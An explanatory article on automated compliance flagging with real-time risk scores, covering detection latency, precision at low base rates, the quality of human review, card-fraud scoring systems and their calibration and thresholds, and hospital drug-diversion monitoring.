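# Automatic flagging of compliance violations by real-time risk scores

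## Events, risk scores and what "without human review" means

Automatic flagging of compliance violations uses software to pick out actions, by people or machines, that appear to break a law, a contract or an organisation's own rules. The software monitors an event stream, a continuing series of time-stamped entries that it processes as they arrive. An entry might record a card payment, a log-in, a withdrawal from a hospital drug cabinet or a command that an AI agent runs. A model assigns each event, or the person or account behind it, a risk score, which is a number that expresses how likely or how serious a violation is. When the score passes a set threshold, the system raises a flag. In some organisations an investigator then reads the flag and decides what to do, while in others the system blocks the payment or closes the account before anybody has looked.

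The older way to find violations is the periodic audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for people who check an organisation's controls from the inside. Its 2025 guide, *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, describes the usual audit as retrospective, because auditors test controls on a cycle, "perhaps months after" the activity, using a sample of transactions. Continuous methods test much larger samples, or every transaction, as the business goes along. The guide calls this "continuous auditing" when auditors do it and "continuous monitoring" when management does, a difference that matters more for independence than for how the software works.

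### One violation, two methods

Suppose a purchasing clerk sets up a sham supplier and approves a false invoice from it every Monday from 2 March 2026. The company makes 2,000 payments a month, and on the first day of each month its auditors check a random sample of 50 payments from the previous month. Assume, generously, that they recognise any false invoice they see. In a month with four false invoices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 10%. The cumulative chance of discovery does not pass 50% until the seventh audit, on 1 October. Suppose the auditors discover the fraud then and the supplier is blocked on 9 October. By that date the company has paid 32 false invoices.

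Now suppose software scores every payment within a fifth of a second, on a scale of 100, with the threshold at 80. The first false invoice scores 30. It is for a modest sum from a new supplier, and many honest invoices look like it. The score climbs over the following weeks because the same clerk approves every invoice, the sums are just under the limit that requires a second signature, and no deliveries match the invoices. The sixteenth invoice, on 15 June, scores 82 and is flagged. An investigator gets to it the following week and blocks the supplier on 24 June, but a seventeenth payment has gone out by then.

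| | Monthly audit | Continuous scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Violation begins | 2 March | 2 March |
| First flag | 1 October | 15 June |
| Supplier blocked | 9 October | 24 June |
| Processing delay | up to a month | 0.2 seconds |
| Detection latency | 213 days | 105 days |
| Response time | 8 days | 9 days |

Processing delay is the time from an event's arrival to its score. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to the first flag on it, and response time is the time from that flag to the action that stops or corrects the violation. Lead time is how much earlier scoring flagged the violation than the audit did, which is 108 days here.

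A claim that a system works "in milliseconds" normally refers to processing delay. In the example, the software scored sixteen false invoices almost instantly, but the fraud still ran for fifteen weeks before the first flag. A score can use only evidence that has already arrived, and a threshold low enough to flag the first invoice would also have flagged many honest new suppliers. Detection latency grows further if the record that would reveal the violation sits in another organisation's database and arrives late, or if the stream does not cover the place where the violation happens. Automatic action can cut response time to almost nothing, but it does not change detection latency.

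Real frauds tend to run longer than the invented one did under either method. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, as did the median fraud that internal audit uncovered, but the median was 7 months for frauds that automated monitoring of transactions or data uncovered. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $100,000 for those caught in the following six months.

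The five-month difference may not be due to automation. The monitoring may catch simpler frauds, organisations that install it may have better controls in general, and frauds that nobody discovered are missing from the data. There are also few cases, since ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method includes only 50 detected by automated monitoring, compared with 341 detected through tips from employees, customers and others. Still, seven months is a long time, which suggests that scoring events in milliseconds does not ensure fast detection, even if some of these monitoring systems ran in batches and not in real time.

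### Learned scores, fixed rules and data matches

A flag can come from a risk score, a fixed rule or a data match, and a risk score can be produced without machine learning. A learned score comes from a model whose weights are fitted to past honest and dishonest cases rather than set by hand. It can become less accurate as behaviour or data change, a problem called drift. A fixed rule is a condition people wrote beforehand, such as "flag any employee who clocks in late five times in a month". A data match compares two records about the same person and flags any discrepancy.

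Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched income figures from the tax office against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and counts both systems that follow predefined rules and systems that use AI as automated decision-making.

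The system used in Polish job centres is harder to classify. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with its own kinds of assistance. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, the software assigned between 0 and 8 points to each piece of data about a person, and the total determined the group. The total is a score, but it behaves like a rule because the designers fixed the points in advance. A learned score also involves a rule, however elaborate the model, because somebody chose the threshold at which it triggers a flag.

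The three methods go wrong in different ways. A badly written rule makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, and anyone who can read the rule may be able to find the fault. A data match can flag the wrong person even when it compares the records correctly, because one record is out of date, covers a different period or belongs to someone else with the same name. Errors in a learned score are often hard to trace to a single cause, and a change in the customers or staff can cause new errors even if the software hasn't changed.

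### How often a flag is wrong

Take a system that processes 1,000,000 events a day, of which 1,000 are real violations. The base rate, the share of all events that are violations, is 0.1%. Let recall, the share of real violations that the system flags, be 90%, and let the false positive rate, the share of innocent events that it flags, be 1%. The system then flags 900 of the violations and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent events, which makes 9,990 wrong flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. In general:

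precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

So a system with a 1% false positive rate can be wrong in 92% of its flags. The first figure is a share of all innocent events, and the second is a share of all flags. Sellers tend to quote the first, but the second determines how many false alarms reviewers find in their queue. It is so high mainly because violations are rare. If a tenth of the events were violations, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 91%, so results from a test set with a high proportion of known frauds are a poor guide to performance on a live stream. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the system above classifies 99.0% of events correctly, while a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

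An organisation can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 60%. Each day, the system then makes 600 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of about 38%, and misses 400 violations. A higher threshold also increases detection latency. For example, the purchasing clerk's score would have taken longer to reach a threshold of 90.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, since investigators can check the flagged events and count the actual violations. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on violations that nobody flagged, which may never be discovered. An organisation can estimate recall by examining a random sample of unflagged events, but at a base rate of 0.1% the sample must be large to contain more than a handful of violations. Readers of any published recall figure therefore have reason to ask how the missed violations were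 found.

Human review also takes a lot of labour. At five minutes a flag, reviewing 10,890 flags a day takes about 900 hours, a full day's work for about 114 people. An organisation that does not want to pay for that can flag less, let the system act without review, or keep the reviewers but give them very little time per flag.

### Who looks, and when

A flag marks a suspected violation, while an automatic action is a consequence, such as a declined payment or a suspended account, that follows the flag without a person deciding on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. If a script emailed the warning instead, the warning would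 be an automatic action.

Human review means that a person examines the flag with the authority and the information to overturn it. Organisations arrange it in four ways:

1. Review before the consequence: nothing happens to anyone until a person has examined the flag and decided.
2. Review afterwards: the system acts at once and a person checks later, either every case or a sample. A wrong consequence lasts at least until the check.
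3. Review on appeal: a person looks only if somebody affected objects.
4. No review: the system acts and nobody looks, whether or not anyone objects.

Strictly, only the last of these is "without human review". In ordinary use, the phrase often also covers review afterwards and review on appeal, because the consequence still takes effect before a person has looked at the case. The ICO draws its legal line in much the same place, so a bank that reviews a credit decision only when the customer challenges it has no meaningful human involvement.

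A process that an organisation calls human review may involve little review in practice. In 2023 the American newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna handled certain claims. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, it went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, and said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

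Cigna's system applied a fixed rule about insurance cover and did not look for wrongdoing, but reviewers could treat any queue of flags the same way. At 1.2 seconds each, one person could clear the 10,890 flags of the earlier example in under four hours. Cigna formally had review before the consequence. If the former employees are right, though, its doctors signed without seeing the files and could not have found mistakes in them, so in practice patients got review only on appeal. Appeals were also rare, and one company document gave an expected rate of 5%. ProPublica followed one patient, himself a physician, who appealed first to Cigna, where another doctor rejected his case. He won only when an outside reviewer read his record, seven months after the disputed blood test.

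Very fast decisions are the crudest sign that a human review is empty, but slower decisions are little evidence that it is real. Clerks in Polish job centres could reject the category the computer assigned, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. That rate alone could mean either that the system was excellent or that the clerks were reluctant to overrule it. Their reasons suggest reluctance, since they mostly lacked the time to consider a case in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Practice also differed between offices. In many, clerks in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they used its result as one part of a wider assessment.

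The amount of human review can differ even between two people in the same queue. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on employers that use automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates get a human decision, but the decision on the red ones is effectively automated. An investigator who reads the doubtful flags closely and confirms the highest-scoring ones with little scrutiny would produce the same split, and the people facing the most severe consequences would get the least review.

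Time and expertise do not guarantee meaningful review either. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Incentives can also weaken review. Robodebt's staff had the formal power to stop a faulty debt notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many went out without proper review. EDPS therefore says that reviewers need not only the power to override a decision but also the relevant information, real freedom to disagree, and goals consistent with catching errors.

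An outsider can check some of this. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists caps on each reviewer's workload, a record of every override, audits of a sample of decisions (it mentions 10%) and deliberately planted errors. The planted errors are the most informative, because the organisation knows the right answers beforehand and can count how many errors its reviewers catch. Override rates are harder to interpret. A very low rate may mean a good system or a passive reviewer, and a high rate, as EDPS points out, is a sign that the system was not fit for use.

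## How card payments are scored and declined in real time

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank has a fraction of a second to approve or decline the payment, so software makes the decision. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes one such system at a European retail bank. The system scores about 4.2 million payments a day, each within 200 milliseconds. The bank eventually confirms about 0.08% of them, roughly 3,400 a day, as fraud. When the estimated probability of fraud passes a threshold, the system blocks the payment automatically or sends it to an analyst, depending on the amount and on how clear-cut the score is.

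Suppose a thief buys stolen card details and uses them to make three £40 online purchases, at 13:00, 13:30 and 14:00. The bank approves the first two but declines the third, which is for a gift card. None of the purchases looks unusual on its own, so the decline depends on the history the system keeps for the card.

### The event log and the card's history

Each request arrives as an event, a record of the card number, amount, currency, type of shop, time and way the card details were entered. The system first adds it to the end of an event log, which other programs can read but not rewrite. *Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in an engine of the same name built by Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. The engine uses Apache Kafka, a common open-source log. If a machine crashes, its replacement rereads the log from the last saved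 position and rebuilds the lost totals. It also checks each event's identifier so that a payment it reads twice counts only once.

One machine can't keep up with millions of cards, so Railgun divides the stream into partitions, each handled by a single processor. A formula assigns each card number to a partition, always the same one for the same card. That processor therefore receives all of the card's payments in the order they entered the log, and can update the card's totals without consulting another machine. Railgun also tracks each merchant's history, because a sudden run of stolen cards at one website is informative. To do this, it publishes a second copy of each payment event, grouped by merchant, then combines the card's and the merchant's figures into one reply.

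Grouping payments by merchant creates a bottleneck when a merchant is very busy. *Accelerated Dataflow* (Jiang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), which discusses Google's streaming service, explains that a system that must process every event exactly once generally cannot split the work for one key, such as one merchant, between machines. The load is also very uneven. In the payment data examined in *Decoupling Inference from State Updates in Low-Latency Feature Engines via Probabilistic Thinning* (Peres, Perez and colleagues, 2026), about 4% of merchants generated nearly 80% of the events.

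### Time windows and late events

Every payment has an event time, when the purchase took place, and an arrival time, when the record reached the system. The two are usually almost identical, but a card terminal that loses its connection may send an afternoon's purchases all at once in the evening. A system that counted by arrival time would record a burst of spending that never happened. Counting by event time avoids this, but the system then has to add late payments to a period it has already processed.

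Railgun stores events in small groups and can keep a group open for a set time to accept late events. Once the group closes, the engine either discards a late event or changes its timestamp, depending on the settings. It never delays a decision to wait for a missing event. A late record can therefore improve the next score on a card, but it doesn't change a score the bank has already acted on.

Many fraud rules count events in a time window, for example "block a payment if the card has made more than four in the last five minutes". To save memory, many streaming engines use hopping windows, which start at fixed intervals. Suppose five-minute windows start every minute, and a card makes payments at 12:00:30, 12:02, 12:03, 12:04 and 12:05:20. All five fall within five minutes of each other. But the window that starts at 12:00 ends before the last payment, and the one that starts at 12:01 misses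 the first, so neither counts more than four and the rule never fires. A fraudster who works out the interval can time purchases to avoid triggering the rule.

A sliding window avoids the gap because the system recalculates it whenever a payment arrives. Shorter hops only reduce the gap, and they require more running totals. A one-hour window needs 12 totals for each measure if it hops every five minutes, and 3,600 if it hops every second. Railgun keeps the events themselves on disk and loads into memory only those about to enter or leave a window. In Feedzai's own benchmark, it responded to 99.9% of events in under 250 milliseconds at a load of one million events a second.

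### Decayed counters

A system can also summarise a card's history without storing the individual payments. A decayed counter keeps one total and the time of its last update, and lets old spending fade:

S(t) = S(previous) · e^(−λΔt) + x

Here x is the new payment, Δt is the time since the previous one and λ sets the speed of fading. For a half-life of one hour, λ is ln 2 ÷ 60, or about 0.0116 per minute, and any total shrinks to 70.7% of its value in 30 minutes. If the card had been idle before the thief used it, the counter develops as follows:

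- 13:00: £40
- 13:30: £40 × 0.707 + £40 = £68.28
- 14:00: £68.28 × 0.707 + £40 = £88.28

With no further payments, the decayed total would fall to about £44 by 15:00. A plain one-hour total would count the first £40 in full for an hour and then drop it, whereas the decayed total reduces its weight gradually. The same formula with x = 1 gives a decayed count of payments, and dividing the total by this count gives an average. Systems keep several of these with different half-lives, because a burst of payments shows up in the short ones and the cardholder's normal habits in the long ones.

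The system can easily correct a counter when an event arrives late, but it may already have made a decision using the wrong value. If the record of the 13:30 payment did not arrive until 14:05, the system would score the 14:00 payment with a counter of only £60. At 14:05 it could add the missing £40, reduced for the 35 minutes since the purchase, and the counter would be right from then on, but the thief might already have the gift card.

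Each update means reading the stored total, changing it and writing it back, and at high volumes the writes become a major load on the system. Peres and colleagues, who also work at Feedzai, describe a system that scores every payment but saves the new total only with a probability that falls as a card or merchant gets busier. When it saves, it adds the payment divided by that probability. If the probability is one in ten, a £40 payment adds £400 when it is saved and nothing otherwise, so the total is right on average, though noisier. In their experiments, up to 90% of events needed no write, and predictions were as good as before or slightly better. Quiet cards are hardly affected, because nearly all their payments still lead to a write.

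Stored totals can also go stale when the stream falls behind, and the model then scores payments against an old history without raising an error. With a 70-minute backlog, the thief's third payment would look like the first activity of the day. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) tested this with synthetic data, in simulation and on a working pipeline, and found a predictable level of lag at which decisions collapsed. Some features can be older. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), richer descriptions of each card's past improved precision by 91.4% when the researchers recalculated them only once every 35 days. A cardholder's habits change slowly enough for that, but a counter meant to catch three purchases in an hour doesn't work if it is an hour out of date.

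### From history to a score

The simplest way to use these features is a fixed rule, such as the one about five payments in five minutes. Banks still use rules alongside learned models. Rules are quick to change and easy to explain, but a rule that weighed dozens of features together would be impossible to write by hand.

The European bank uses boosted trees fitted to past payments. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the decayed total is above £80, whether the shop is abroad and whether the device is new. Each path through the tests ends in a number. The training program builds one small tree, fits the next to the errors that remain, and repeats this many times. The score is the sum of the trees' numbers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's model has 87 features, including the distance from the cardholder's home region, whether the device matches a known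 one, and the count and total of payments over one hour, 24 hours and seven days, relative to the cardholder's normal behaviour. The model processes each payment separately, so these features have to contain all the history the trees use.

A sequence model learns for itself what to keep from the past. Branco, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, describe one that stores a "state" for every card, which is a list of 64 or 128 numbers per layer. When a payment arrives, the system fetches the card's state, combines it with the payment to produce a score and a new state, and saves the new state for next time. The update has the form

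s(new) = z · s(old) + (1 − z) · s(candidate)

where the network calculates both the candidate state and z, a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, from the payment and the old state. It resembles a decayed counter, except that the rate of forgetting is no longer fixed. A routine supermarket purchase might leave the state nearly unchanged, and a sudden cash withdrawal might overwrite much of it.

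Branco and colleagues, most of them Feedzai staff, compared such a network with boosted trees that used about 100 engineered features. The data covered one billion transactions at one large European financial institution and four billion at another. At the first institution, which had asked for a precision of 15%, the network's recall was 9.7 percentage points higher than the trees'. At the second, which had asked for 5,000 card alerts a day, recall was 3.2 points higher, and Feedzai estimated that the network caught about €8 million more fraud over the one-month test. In a day-long test at 500 payments a second, the network took 4 milliseconds on average, and 99.999% of predictions took less than 127 milliseconds. Feedzai's usual set-up averaged 2 to 3 milliseconds.

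These delays are impressively short, but the paper reports recall only as a difference between the two models, to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how much fraud either model missed. The client had requested 15% precision, which means that about 17 of every 20 flags would be wrong. At that precision, a model that catches more fraud also flags more honest payments, nearly six for each extra fraud, and the network's false positive rate was higher than the trees'.

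Newer models are larger. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) presents a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that Visa's research department trained on payment records. In Visa's own tests, it improved on the company's production systems by 111% in detecting abnormal behaviour. This is again a relative figure from the company that owns both systems, and it does not show how many genuine payments the model would stop. Larger models also do not solve the problem of cards with little history. In the Feedzai network, a new card's state starts as all zeros. *PersonaAgent* (2026), which concerns the models that score Visa payments, proposes grouping cards and merchants by behaviour, so that a model can use evidence from similar cards or merchants when one has few records.

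### Calibration

A model that ranks payments correctly from safe to suspicious can still give misleading probabilities. Its scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of fraud, so that about 9% of payments scored 0.09 turn out to be fraudulent. To check this, analysts group past payments by score range and compare the average score in each group with the share of confirmed fraud.

Training often upsets calibration. Because fraud is so rare, engineers usually raise its share of the training data. Suppose they keep every fraudulent payment but only one in 100 of the genuine ones. The model's estimated odds of fraud will then be 100 times too high. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data, but 1 to 100 in the live stream, or a probability of about 1%. The engineers can correct for the sampling with this arithmetic, or fit a correction curve to a later set of payments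 whose outcomes they know. Without a correction, a bank that declined everything above 0.5 would block about 100 genuine payments for each fraudulent one among payments scoring just above 0.5.

### Choosing the threshold

Once the score is a calibrated probability p, a bank can derive the threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here the decline of a genuine payment, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, the approval of a fraud. A decline has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the payment was genuine. An approval has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Declining is cheaper when

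p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false decline costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 10, the bank should decline any payment whose probability of fraud is above 1/11, or about 0.09. It would then decline a payment that is 90% likely to be legitimate, because declining has a lower expected cost than approving. The low precision at Feedzai's client therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is poor. It can result from the cost the institution assigns to inconveniencing customers relative to missing fraud.

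The estimated cost of a false decline is the least reliable part of the calculation. The bank can read the cost of a fraud from its books, but a false decline also loses the shop a sale and embarrasses the customer, and the bank bears only part of that harm. If it leaves out what others lose, it sets the threshold too low. The right threshold also depends on the payment amount. If a false decline costs £5 whatever the amount, the threshold is about 9% for a £50 payment and 1% for a £500 payment, so a single threshold for all payments is a compromise.

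Some institutions set a limit on mistakes rather than putting a price on them. One of Feedzai's clients specified a precision, and the other specified a daily number of alerts. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) allows false positives on up to 0.15% of genuine payments. A bank can calculate the threshold from any of these limits beforehand. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) fixes the threshold for an online banking system during testing, so the live system only has to compare the score with the threshold before it halts a payment or asks for extra checks.

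### Approve, ask for proof or decline

Instead of approving or refusing a payment outright, most systems can also ask the customer for proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to a phone. The same reasoning can be used to decide when to ask. Suppose that asking a genuine customer costs 0.1, because it is a nuisance and some people give up. Suppose also that a thief passes the check one time in five, so the expected cost of asking is 2 if the payment is fraudulent.

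| Action | Cost if the customer is genuine | Cost if the payment is fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 10 |
| Ask for proof | 0.1 | 2 |
| Decline | 1 | 0 |

The expected costs are 10p for approval, 0.1 + 1.9p for a request for proof and 1 − p for a decline. Approval is cheapest when p is below about 1.2%, a request from there to about 31%, and a decline above that. Many honest customers whom a single 9% threshold would have turned away now only have to enter a code.

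If the thief's three payments scored 0.4%, 1% and 35%, the system would approve the first two and decline the third, even though a 35% score means the payment was more likely to be genuine than fraudulent. A cardholder who bought three presents online in an hour could have produced the same record.

The benefit depends on how well the proof works. If thieves got past half the requests, the range in which asking is best would shrink to between 2% and 15%, and the bank would have to decline more payments outright. UK Finance (2026), the trade association of British banks, reports that criminals trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use them to make purchases or add the card to a digital wallet.

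Since 2020, European law has required strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs such as a password and a phone, unless an exemption applies. In a joint report, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank found that card payments with strong authentication were generally less prone to fraud than those without it (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement doesn't apply. Those payments differ in other ways too, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap. Criminals have also adapted, and in newer frauds they often target exempt payments or manipulate cardholders into authenticating the payment themselves.

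### Labels that arrive late

To train a model or check its calibration, a bank needs labels that record which payments were fraudulent. Most labels come from customers disputing a charge or investigators confirming an alert, and both take time. Some labels are wrong because people occasionally dispute purchases they did make.

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) used real data from a large payment company to measure how long it takes to confirm card fraud. Investigators had confirmed fewer than 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and fewer than 30% within a day. Banks blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days, but some cardholders reported a fraud only weeks later. A bank that trained a model on yesterday's payments and treated every undisputed payment as legitimate would mislabel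 more than 70% of the cards thieves first used that day.

The delays arise because fraud detection is split into two stages. Nguyen and colleagues describe a first system that runs during the payment, has about 100 milliseconds, and favours precision over recall because wrongly blocking a customer is unpleasant for everyone. It leaves much of the fraud to a slower analysis afterwards, which alerts investigators, who can then block the card. An investigator therefore reviews the case before the card is blocked, but nobody reviews a payment declined in real time unless the customer complains.

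The researchers used the waiting time to improve the slower analysis. More than 90% of the compromised cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, so they gave a sequence model the payments after the suspicious one as well as those before it. A first purchase in a foreign country is less alarming if the next three come from the same town. On more than 30 million real transactions, this model outperformed one that used only earlier payments. It can't inform the decision at the till because the later payments have not happened yet.

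Late fraud labels also limit how much banks gain from cooperating. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* tested a way for institutions to share disguised device identifiers to catch fraud rings that use many cards. With the same number of false alarms, institutions that shared identifiers caught significantly more ring fraud than each caught alone. Banks' delays in confirming fraud limited the gain, which disappeared when the rings kept changing devices.

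### Drift

Fraud changes during the delay before labels arrive. According to UK Finance, the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud in the UK fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. A model trained on the earlier cases might have learned to flag large sums and missed the smaller ones. Honest customers' spending also changes, for instance at Christmas or when a new shop becomes popular.

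Some drift detectors look for a rise in the model's error rate, which nobody can calculate until labels arrive. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) points out that these detectors get worse when the delay is long, because there may be hardly any recent labels to examine. Other detectors track the payments themselves and need no labels. They respond to changes in amounts or types of shop, so they can raise an alarm over a harmless seasonal change and can miss a new fraud that looks like ordinary shopping.

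*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses two models to handle the delay in getting labels. One learns from the large set of older payments whose labels have arrived, and the other from the much smaller set of recent alerts that investigators have checked. The final score is a weighted combination of the two models' scores. The second model keeps up with new kinds of fraud, but it learns only from payments that were already suspicious enough to raise an alert.

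### Payments that never get a label

The usual label never arrives for a declined payment, because no money leaves the account and the cardholder has nothing to dispute. In the example, the cardholder will probably report the 13:00 and 13:30 payments when she reads her statement, but no dispute will confirm that the system was right to decline the 14:00 payment. If she had made all three purchases herself, the bank might never have learned that the decline was a mistake unless she called to complain.

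*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to whether the payment was fraudulent, performance figures are out of date but otherwise sound. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the figures are biased, and waiting longer does not correct them. Drift detectors have the same limitation because they use only the payments that somebody verified.

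Suppose a bank's customers make 10,000 payments a month to a newly popular foreign shop. The model gives each payment a 20% probability of fraud, but only 5% are fraudulent. The bank declines any payment scored above 9%, so it declines them all, including 9,500 legitimate ones a month. With an accurate score of 5%, it would approve them all. When the bank retrains the model on approved payments, the new data contain none from this shop, so retraining doesn't correct the error. If the bank counts its declines as confirmed fraud, the error gets worse, because the model learns that every payment to the shop is fraudulent.

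To learn how many of the payments it declines are fraudulent, the bank could run a random audit, approving a small random share of them and waiting to see what happens. If it let through 1% of those 10,000 payments, it would expect about five frauds among 100, enough to show that an estimated fraud rate of 20% is far too high. In retraining, the bank would count each of the 100 payments a hundred times, to represent the 99 others it declined. The audit would let through about five frauds a month that the bank could have stopped. That may be hard to defend to the customers concerned, even with a refund, though wrongly declining the other 9,500 payments also harmed customers. Asking customers for proof of identity is a cheaper way to gather evidence, but it is less reliable because a thief with a stolen passcode looks like an honest customer.

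### How much fraud the systems stop, and how many honest payments

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* is unusual in reporting every count needed to judge a model. In its test period, the main model caught 1,141 fraudulent payments and missed 2,923, a recall of 28%. It wrongly flagged 190 genuine payments and correctly passed 113,854, a false positive rate of 0.167%. Its precision was 86%.

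But 3.4% of the payments in that test were fraudulent, about 43 times the share at the European bank. If the model had the same recall and false positive rate on that bank's 4.2 million daily payments, it would stop about 940 frauds, miss 2,400 and wrongly decline 7,000 genuine payments. Precision would be about 12%. This is only an illustration, because the model might do better or worse on other data.

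National figures on card fraud reflect every security measure, not just scoring. UK Finance counts £594.9 million lost to fraud on UK-issued cards in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and £1.33 billion of card fraud that banks prevented, up 12%. Banks therefore stopped about 69% of attempted card fraud by value, compared with 61% in 2016. Losses as a share of card spending fell by about a third over the same period, but the number of cases doubled, reaching 3.78 million in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The average loss per case has fallen from £410 in 2015 to £158. Faster detection may have contributed to that, but UK Finance credits passcodes and other authentication, which criminals get round only for smaller sums. In the European Economic Area, the EBA reports that card fraud rose by 29% in 2024, to €1.33 billion.

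The figure for prevented fraud is an imperfect measure of how well banks stop fraud, because it also rises when criminals try more often. It could also include legitimate payments that a bank declined by mistake without ever realising it, since nobody disputes a payment that didn't go through.

Companies claim larger effects. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats several of their figures. Stripe, a payment processor, says its Radar system cuts fraudulent charges by more than half and lowers false positives. Visa says its Advanced Authorization system scores payments in under 100 milliseconds and has reduced fraud losses at some banks by up to 40%. Neither figure comes from an independent test, and the 40% is the best result among Visa's customers.

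Evidence on false declines is thinner still, and most of it comes from surveys by firms that sell remedies. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* cites a 2026 survey of online merchants in which false positives kept rising while overall fraud fell for the second year in a row. American Banker reports that, according to the payment company Adyen, fraud losses fell by 20% in 2025 and half of merchants had experienced false declines. Mastercard, citing research by the consultancy Datos Insights, says that 69% of participants named high false positive rates as a leading concern of their executives. An older survey, Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, estimated that about one in 15 US consumers had a payment wrongly declined on suspicion of fraud in 2017.

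These surveys measure how common the complaint is, not the share of genuine payments that banks decline. Merchants also cannot easily know that share, because a customer whose card is declined may buy elsewhere. A card network or bank could estimate it through random audits and publish the results, along with the same system's recall and delay over the same period.

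## Drug theft and record snooping in hospitals

Hospitals can block suspicious activity less readily than banks can. Most bank customers have another way to pay if a payment is declined, but a nurse who can't open the drug cabinet in an emergency, or a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's chart, may be unable to treat someone in time. Hospitals therefore give staff broad access and look for abuse afterwards. Software can score each drug withdrawal or record access, but the flag normally goes to an investigator instead of blocking access.

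Two American studies from 2022 tested whether such monitoring helps find or stop violations sooner. One looked at drug theft by staff, which hospitals call diversion, and the other looked at employees who open patients' records without a work reason. Each study has at least one author from a company that sells monitoring software.

### How a stolen drug shows up in the records

Drug theft is hard to see because the thief usually had every right to handle the drug. Suppose a nurse takes 100 micrograms of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, from a cabinet that records who opened it. The patient needs only 50. The nurse must discard the rest in front of a colleague, a step called wasting. If the records show 50 micrograms given and 20 wasted, 30 are missing:

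missing = dispensed − given − wasted − returned − transferred

If the nurse logs all 50 leftover micrograms as wasted and a busy colleague signs without looking, the records will show no missing drug. The software then has to rely on indirect signs, such as a long delay before the wasting.

The cabinet records what staff took out and the patient's chart records what they gave, so even the simple subtraction needs two systems. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, combined five kinds of data from ten hospitals in four health systems:

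- electronic patient records, with the doses given and patients' pain scores
- dispensing cabinets, with withdrawals and waste
- the central pharmacy's inventory system
- purchases from drug wholesalers
- the staff time clock

Combining data from these systems allows checks that would be impossible with any one of them. A shipment that left the wholesaler but never fully reached the pharmacy's inventory suggests theft by a courier or someone in the pharmacy. A withdrawal by someone who had already clocked out is suspicious, and so are large withdrawals for patients who report little pain. Combining the data took a lot of work. The researchers had to match drug codes between systems and, in some hospitals, usernames too, because a nurse might appear under her married name in one system and her maiden name in another. One health system supplied no wholesaler or time-clock data.

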